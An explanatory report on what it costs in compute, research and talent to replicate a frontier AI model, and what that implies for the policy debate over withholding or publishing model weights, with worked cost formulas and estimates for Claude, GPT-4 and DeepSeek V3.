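# Compute, Data and Talent Costs as Barriers to Replicating Frontier AI Models

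## Why the cost of replication matters for withholding weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at a given date. Some developers sell access to their frontier models but withhold the weights, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open. Governments and researchers disagree about whether developers should withhold the strongest models, mainly because a model that helps a biologist or a security engineer can also help someone who wants to cause harm. The US government debated a ban on open release in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

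One objection to withholding a model's weights is that others will soon build an equivalent model, so withholding them achieves nothing. The usual answer is that very few organisations can afford to. Which is right depends a good deal on the cost of replication, which can be estimated.

### What a developer withholds

A language model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes in text as numbers, transforms it layer by layer, and predicts what comes next. Training sets the weights, which form a very large file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run, copy or change the model.

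Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, has its attempts scored and is adjusted towards those that scored well. The score may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

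All of this is arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Chips that can do this much arithmetic are expensive, and so are the data and the specialists. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. This figure is only a rough guide, because the total varies considerably with what is counted.

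A developer that offers only paid access runs the model on its own computers. Customers send requests through an application or a programming interface (API) and receive the output, but never the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer can then monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or retire the model. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can also fine-tune the model (train it further on other data) and can remove the safeguards in the process. Paid access therefore lets customers use the model's capability only under supervision.

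An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes such models from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code. Of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined, none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Someone who downloads one of these releases can run and adapt the model but has no instructions for making another. This matters for the cost of independent replication, which means building an equally capable model without the original's weights.

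### The argument that withholding is futile

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Nuclear weapons controls have been enormously costly, but they are at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The core techniques of AI, they argue, are well known, and adversaries, especially states, can match the frontier within months. They accept export controls on advanced chips, a possible bottleneck, as a modest measure. But chip controls do little to keep a capability from people who can download a model that has it or buy access to one. On their account, restriction delays adversaries by a few months at most, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could end even that delay.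 They would put the effort into resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids.

Publication is also irreversible. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A single developer with enough money to replicate a withheld model and a reason to publish the result could therefore make a comparable model permanently available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect control over the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows.

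Suppose, for illustration, that each developer able to reach a given capability level has a 20 percent chance of publishing its weights within the year, independently of the others. With two such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. With five it is 67 percent, and with twenty it is 99 percent. High costs limit the number of developers, but under these assumptions five are enough to make publication likely.

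Withheld weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of this as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. High training costs don't prevent theft, and they make the weights more worth stealing.

People who work on making open models safer can sound equally resigned. Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, subtitled his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". His evidence is that in 2025 a new and very capable open-weight model appeared every few weeks. This shows what developers chose to do under that year's conditions.

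### The argument from cost

Those conditions may not last. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blog post by an admirer of open models, argues that continued open releases are not inevitable. Training is expensive and becoming more so, and the author is almost certain that no company now releasing open models earns back what it spends on them. The author attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic over everyone else, the prestige of open development and lax regulation. The author also doubts that a Chinese laboratory would keep publishing if it overtook Claude and GPT, and notes that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped releasing them when it seemed to be ahead. These claims about motives are conjecture, but they cast doubt on the calculation above, which assumed that developers choose independently. Developers that publish for the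 same reasons may also stop together, in which case having five potential publishers makes a release hardly more likely than having one.

Most of those who might misuse a frontier model cannot pay for the chips, data and people to train one, but adapting a published model is far cheaper. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, expected this gap in cost to keep widening. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives away the one component that the recipient could not have produced. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared open release to being able to buy "nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain, according to The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*. The comparison is persuasive only if the people who download the weights could not have trained such a model themselves.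 NTIA applied similar reasoning to states, arguing that a country under American chip controls could download American weights and avoid much of the hardware investment needed to develop equally good models of its own.

Withholding weights can be worthwhile even if it only delays replication. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to stop the spread of AI capabilities indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She still values the months or years between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", because defenders who know what is coming can use that time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan also grant that giving defenders more time can help. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the delay lasts and whom it delays.

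In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA advised the US President that there was not enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the field and keep the ability to act. The monitoring would include measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it.

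NTIA's test was marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what already exists. For an unreleased model, the test includes a comparison with weights already in circulation, and replication costs matter most in that comparison. Another model adds little risk if anyone can already download one with the same capability, but it may add a lot if nobody else is likely to build or publish one for years. NTIA wrote before the strong Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026, so its reading of the evidence is dated, but its method is still useful.

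### Three claims that people run together

The argument from cost contains three separate claims:

1. Few organisations can train a model at the frontier today.
2. Few will be able to reach today's frontier level later.
3. Those who cannot train such a model have no other way to the capability.

The evidence for the claim about today is good, and opponents of restriction accept it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues against restricting access, partly because the vast majority of nations and organisations cannot train or host frontier models. It cites data from the research group Epoch AI that give the United States roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent.

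Methods and chips keep improving, so today's level of performance may not stay out of reach. As Toner explains, the cost of training the very best model rises steadily while the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls. The falling cost matters to somebody worried about a model that could help a novice attack the power grid, because that ability depends on a fixed level of performance. NTIA thought it quite possible that personal computers would someday train models comparable to the most advanced of 2024.

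How fast the cost of replication is falling is harder to establish, and some popular evidence concerns a different cost. Gomes observes that the most dramatic price reductions have been for running existing models. Being able to use someone else's model cheaply does not show that one could build it cheaply.

Those who cannot afford to train a frontier model may still have another way to get its capabilities. For example, in December 2026 a government without the chips for frontier training can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. The government does not need to train its own model to get any capability that Kimi K3.1 Pro shares with the closed models of three months earlier, because Kimi's developer has already paid for the training. An American company cannot keep those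 capabilities from this government by withholding its own weights, but it may still withhold whatever its newest model can do that Kimi cannot.

Open weights are free to download, but Tse and colleagues note that serving the largest models (running them on hardware to answer requests) and fine-tuning them take substantial computing power and expertise. They conclude that the misuse risk from frontier open weights is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A government without suitable chips could run a smaller model on ordinary servers, as Gomes suggests, but that model would normally be less capable.

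### The question and the steps of the estimate

Whether withholding weights works has no general answer. One has to say which capability, which actor and until when.

An estimate of the barrier to replication needs to specify the capability, because open-weight models can trail closed models overall but by much less on one subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, and other open-weight models of the time did about as well. The estimate also needs to specify the actor, because states, companies and small groups have very different budgets and skills, and the date, because costs fall and other developers publish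 their work.

With these three settled, let T₀ be the earliest date on which the actor could use the capability unsupervised if the developer published the weights, and T₁ the earliest date if the developer withheld them. Withholding delays that actor by T₁ − T₀.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027. If the developer published the weights, a group that cannot train a model itself would need a month to get them running, so T₀ is February. If the developer instead withholds the weights and a rival publishes a model with the same capability in June, the group again needs a month, so T₁ is July. Withholding has then delayed the group by five months. It would make no difference if the group could not run a model of that size at all.

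The difficult quantity is T₁. An estimate of it proceeds as follows:

1. Price the final training run, the one that produces the released model.
2. Add the rest of the research compute, which goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that never reach the public.
3. Divide the total between pretraining and post-training, because an actor who starts from a published base model pays only for the later stage.
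4. Price the data, the human feedback and the training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic score.
5. Count the people, and the know-how that published papers leave out.
6. Project how fast the cost of this fixed capability falls as chips improve and algorithmic efficiency rises, so that the same result takes less compute.
7. Check for cheaper routes, such as building on published weights or distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.
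8. Cost the hardware and skill needed to serve the model once the actor has it.
9. Compare the cheapest route with what the actor can spend.
10. Test the estimate against past cases, by looking at how long other developers actually took to match earlier models.

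## Estimating the cost of the final training run

The first item to price is the final training run, including its post-training. Its cost depends on how much arithmetic the run takes, how quickly the chips do it and what an hour on a chip costs:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives chip-hours, the number of hours the work would take on a single chip.

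### The terms of the formula

A few developers publish the total FLOP of their runs. For other models, outsiders usually estimate pretraining FLOP as 6 × parameters × tokens. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads in training. The factor is 6 because each token takes about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only those weights count. Post-training has to be added separately.

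Peak chip speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that is never idle. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. An estimate therefore has to use the peak speed for the format in which the developer counted its FLOP.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and work stops when parts fail. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, reportedly reached 48 percent. Reinforcement learning tends to lower utilization because the model spends much of that stage generating its attempts one token at a time, which leaves the chips waiting on memory.

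The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The price per chip-hour is either what a cloud company charges or an estimate of what an hour costs a developer that owns its chips.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $160 million at 35 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Each H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 35 percent utilization it does about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The run therefore needs about 80 million chip-hours.

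The $2 is an assumption, and so is the 35 percent. The table gives the cost in millions of dollars for other plausible values.

| Utilization | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 120 | 160 | 240 |
| 25% | 170 | 220 | 340 |
| 15% | 280 | 370 | 560 |

In the table, utilization affects the cost slightly more than price does, because its highest value is 2.3 times its lowest, while the highest price is only twice the lowest. For a closed model, the FLOP count is usually the most uncertain input. Cost is proportional to the FLOP count, so an outsider who guesses 3 × 10^26 for a run that took 10^26 will overstate the cost threefold. Anthropic's disclosure (below) suggests that errors of this size do happen.

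Because cost is proportional to compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would cost about $16 million on the same assumptions.

A cost estimate has to use the speed and price of the same chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An actor with access to the newest chips would therefore probably pay less than the example suggests, and one limited to older chips would pay more.

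The number of chips matters as well as the number of chip-hours. The run would take 67 days on 50,000 H100s but nine years on 1,000, by which time the model would be obsolete.

### Renting, owning and buying

The cost is simplest to estimate when the hardware is rented, because the cloud company's price already covers electricity, networking and the building. However, Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be substantially lower than the public ones, so by default they used the rate for a three-year commitment.

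A developer that owns its chips still has them when the run is over. What the run has cost it, apart from electricity, is the value that the hardware lost in the meantime. This is the amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip is worth 72 percent of its purchase price after one year. For short runs they use an approximation:

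amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

If a new H100 costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, it loses value at a rate of about 32% a year (0.14 × ln 10), or about $1.47 an hour. Electricity adds roughly 9 cents an hour if the chip's share of the server draws about one kilowatt and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The run of 10^26 FLOP then costs about $125 million on owned chips, compared with $160 million on rented ones. The ownership figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out the building, its staff and the interest on any loan. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the rental method gave costs about twice as high on average as the ownership method.

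A developer that owns its chips must buy them before training starts, and neither method gives that upfront cost. Finishing the example run in 90 days takes about 37,000 chips, which cost about $1.5 billion at $40,000 each. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortized cost of $40 million and a purchase cost of $800 million.

The right measure of cost depends on the actor. A large technology company that will use its chips for years should count the amortized cost, while a start-up that can sign a cloud contract should count the rent. A government that no cloud company will serve, or a group that needs to keep its project secret, may have to buy the whole cluster. For these actors, the purchase price is a better measure of the barrier, even if they could later resell the chips or use them for other work.

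### How the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University estimated how fast the cost of frontier training was rising. They selected the 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared. They combined each model's chip-hours with a database of 142 historical hardware and rental prices.

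The amortized cost of the final run, including energy, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Without models trained on Google's TPU chips, the rate is about 3. Google does not sell TPUs, so their costs are estimates.

On average, AI chips made up 44 percent of the cost of a final training run, other server components 29 percent, the network linking the servers 17 percent, and energy 9 percent. Cheap electricity would therefore save little, and someone who obtained only the chips would still have to cover more than half the cost. These shares exclude research staff, who are a large cost over the whole development of a model.

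The growth rate is more reliable than the cost of any one model. For a model trained on GPUs, such as the H100, the 90 percent range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. Very few developers have published both their computing use and their spending, so there is little data to check the estimates against. Meta did, and its logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million for the same run, and the amortized method gave $700,000.

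#### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

If training costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a frontier run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would then be able to finance frontier models. Some in the industry expected costs to reach that level sooner. The paper cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

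With less than a month to go, public estimates are below the forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's database, measured by amortized hardware and energy in 2023 dollars. By July 2026, the record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have taken it to about $740 million. Actual growth was close to 2 times a year, the bottom of the confidence interval.

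The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Renting the chips for such a run would cost about $800 million, assuming 35 percent utilization and a price of $2 per chip-hour. That is close to $1 billion, but the forecast was for amortized cost, which would be around half as much if the average ratio between the two methods holds.

Companies may also have done costlier runs that nobody outside them knows about, since the database has cost estimates for only some models. Bengio and colleagues estimated that current frontier runs cost about $500 million in computing alone and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. That forecast may be late by a year or so, but this would barely change the conclusion about who can pay, because few organisations can spend even $400 million on one run.

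#### The rate of 3.5 times a year

Bengio and colleagues quote a faster rate of growth in training costs, a factor of 3.5 a year, and Epoch AI gives the same number in *Trends in AI* without stating a method. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar now grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.4, close to the quoted rate.

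The growth rates of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year don't contradict each other, because the lower one covers an earlier period and a wider set of models, including game-playing systems such as AlphaZero. But the higher rate is a poor guide to the most expensive runs since GPT-4. Growth of 3.5 times a year from $40 million would have produced a run of about $2.6 billion by July 2026, more than six times the highest public estimate. A projection of what a frontier training run will cost a replicator in 2028 should probably use a rate nearer to 2 or 2.5, with a wide margin of error.

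### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

All these figures rest on estimates of FLOP, and most leading developers keep the true numbers secret for competitive reasons. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new records for capability and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

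Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted about the same figures that day. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports him as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic clarified that the total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

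Given the inputs in the worked example, the final runs of most 2026 Claude models cost less than $160 million each, under a third of the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues gave for a frontier run at the start of the year.

Anthropic's disclosure gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having taken more than 10^26 FLOP. It is also unclear whether the company counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which changes the price by a factor of about two. Nesov also suspects that some releases continue the pretraining of an earlier model. If so, and if Anthropic counted only the added training, a replicator starting from scratch would have to pay for the earlier training as well.

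The disclosure led Nesov to cut his outside estimate of the compute used to train the Opus 4 models, released from 2025 onwards, by about three quarters. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming 650 billion active weights and 120 training tokens per weight. He now supposes about 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per weight, or 27 trillion tokens in total. The rule for pretraining then gives 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

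Nesov's new guess at the FLOP count is a quarter of his old one, but the cost falls by only half because he now also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at half the speed of 8-bit. At 35 percent utilization and $2 per H100-hour, the old guess implied about $240 million and the new one just under $120 million.

Estimates for the largest models still differ widely. Before the disclosure, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). Nesov, writing after the disclosure, uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Under the example's assumptions, these training runs would cost $1.6 billion and $480 million respectively. The disclosure is therefore least informative about the models whose weights Anthropic has most reason to withhold.

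It is debatable how much falling compute requirements weaken the argument from cost. backslashN saw them as bad news for any attempt to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a run that needs less compute can take place on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that a developer using the improved pretraining methods of 2026 would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0.

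The phrase "with the improved pretraining methods" matters because the FLOP in the formula should be what the replicator would need with its own methods, which may be worse than the original developer's. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. A competitor that needs three times the compute for the same result would pay about $480 million where Anthropic pays $160 million. The disclosure shows that a frontier model can be cheaper than outsiders thought, but others may not yet be able to build one at that price, although methods do spread and improve.

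### The $5.6 million model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that competed with the leading closed models of the time. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Press coverage in the following weeks often misreported this as the cost of building the model, and many readers concluded that almost any company could now build a similar one.

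DeepSeek reached the figure with the same formula. The run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the company assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure is plausible, since V3 has 37 billion active weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 35 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, pretraining would take 2.6 million chip-hours and cost $5.3 million, very close to what DeepSeek reported for this stage.

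The low cost of DeepSeek's final run is evidence for the view that withholding is futile. GPT-4's final run, which ended in August 2022, cost $40 million in amortized terms and perhaps twice that at rental prices. But $5.6 million is what DeepSeek's final run would have cost a team that already knew exactly what to do. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $82 million to buy at the $40,000 per chip assumed above.

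Leaving out these costs makes a replicator's task look far cheaper than it is. The mistake is also easy to make with Anthropic's disclosure, because the threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to single models. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that went to serving customers, but the total would pay for about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $160 million each.

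## Adding the cost of experiments and unreleased models

A developer usually spends more on computing before the final training run than on the run itself. It has to find the best model design, data mix and post-training methods by experiment, so it trains small models that differ in one respect and compares them. It then repeats the promising changes at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. It also runs existing models to produce synthetic data, which is text for training other models. Some training runs fail, and others produce models that the developer never releases.

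All of this, along with the final runs, counts as research compute. Anyone who wants to match a withheld model has to pay for some of it, and how much depends largely on what they already know.

### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that draws on the company's listing documents. Nearly $10 billion of the 2026 total came in the third quarter. Anthropic's compute spending has grown by a factor of 4 a year, compared with 3 at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

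Part of the recent increase reflects higher prices. In the third quarter, Anthropic used about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. A newcomer without long-term contracts would probably pay similar prices, so the $2 an hour in the worked example may be too low for it.

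OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In April, Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026. The total will probably be closer to $80 billion if OpenAI spends what it plans to, because Anthropic will spend about $29 billion even if its spending doesn't rise from the third quarter to the fourth.

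Research takes a large part of these sums. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that, of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and less than a third to serving customers. If the rest all went to research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in six months, more than the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training in all of 2025 (Epoch AI, *Company spending breakdown*). The balance may have shifted in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 47 percent. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

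Final runs of the size that Anthropic disclosed would use only a small part of Anthropic's computing capacity. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic had access to the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs 80 million chip-hours, so all those chips together could have finished it in under three days. No company would train a model this way, but the comparison shows roughly how much capacity Anthropic had for experiments.

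### How much of research compute goes on final runs

The best evidence on this comes from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of the models the companies released. It also includes an earlier estimate for OpenAI by Epoch AI, which published the new study too. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures before them.

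| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs | Research compute / final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

OpenAI's figures are for 2024. The Chinese companies had not yet published accounts for all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest twelve months available, which ended in September 2025 for MiniMax and June 2025 for Z.ai. They matched each period to the models the company released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, since a company pays to develop a model before releasing it.

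The result depends on the choice of a one-quarter lag. At a company whose spending triples every year, a two-quarter lag would match the same models to a period with about 24 percent less spending, raising a share of 9.6 percent to 12.6 percent.

Denain and Wu priced the final runs by applying the rental formula to each model's training FLOP, taken mostly from Epoch AI's database. They did not know the true utilization or rental price, so they ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. In most draws, pretraining utilization was between 15 and 35 percent and the price was between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. Each draw used the same utilization and price for all the models, because they reasoned that these depend mainly on the market and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have tended to cancel out, and the results would have looked more certain than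 they are.

The article uses a lower utilization rate for reinforcement learning, but gives the range as 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The lower range would make post-training more expensive and raise the share spent on final runs.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough detail to estimate the model's training compute precisely, and the 90 percent interval for its training cost is $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final training runs but not the research that led to them.

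Z.ai's share, by contrast, may be too high. The company reported what it paid outside providers for research computing but not the cost of the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu think it relied mainly on outside providers, so the error is probably small.

The shares also measure spending rather than the amount of computation. Chips do less useful work per hour in experiments than in final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a company spends 10 percent of its research budget on final runs, and its experiments achieve half the utilization of those runs, the final runs account for about 18 percent of the FLOP. Spending is the right measure for estimating the cost of a replication, but a regulator who wants to know how much computing took place needs the FLOP count.

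Three companies is a small sample, and the two Chinese ones spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did. But final training runs took less than a quarter of the research budget at all three. The figures would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main expense.

### The follower's discount

A later company may not need to repeat the search if it can find out which ideas worked. Denain and Wu list several ways to do this: following publications and rumours, training on the output of frontier models, and studying a model's behaviour for clues to how its developer built it. Even knowing only that something is possible helps a research team decide where to concentrate.

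Most of what OpenAI spent in 2024 went on things other than final training runs, and a well-informed follower might avoid a large part of that spending. This is a serious problem for the argument that cost prevents replication. The follower would still have to test the methods on its own chips and data and find its own bugs.

If followers do save on search, final runs should take a larger share of their research budgets than at a frontier company. MiniMax's share, 22.6 percent, fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's answers on a large scale, which would be one way to save. But Z.ai's share is 12.3 percent, close to OpenAI's 9.6 percent, and MiniMax's is also close to OpenAI's if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

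Data from more companies would help, but the final run's share of spending is a weak test of whether followers save money, because a follower can spend its savings on other research. Suppose a frontier company spends $900 million on search and $100 million on the final run, so the final run's share is 10 percent. A follower that needs only $200 million of search for the same run has a share of 33 percent. If it then spends another $600 million on new products, its share falls to 11 percent, even though matching the original model still cost it only $300 million.

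Total budgets are not much better as evidence. MiniMax's total spending on research compute was about 3 percent of OpenAI's in 2024, and Z.ai's was about 4 percent. Both companies were behind the frontier and benefited from later methods, so these percentages don't show what it would have cost to match OpenAI's models.

### The compute behind published methods

The discount should be largest where the original developers have published their methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computing it took to develop such methods. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he looked up the original paper and, where it gave enough detail, added up the FLOP of all its experiments and noted the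 speed of the hardware.

The experiments behind an innovation often take very little compute. Those in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. At the worked example's prices, they would cost about $64 today. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in a transformer, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,000. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any FLOP, since they do the same calculation more efficiently and a short test is enough to check them. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a training run among chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

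Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. About half would have been possible with the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2, or with eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

The requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.6 million in the example, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A university department would struggle to pay for that, though it is only a hundredth of the example run.

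Work that Barnett could not count probably explains much of the gap between the low cost of innovations and the billions of dollars that companies spend on research compute. His totals cover the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, so they leave out failed ideas and most of the later tests at larger scale. They also leave out post-training and everything closed laboratories have not disclosed. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could have used less.

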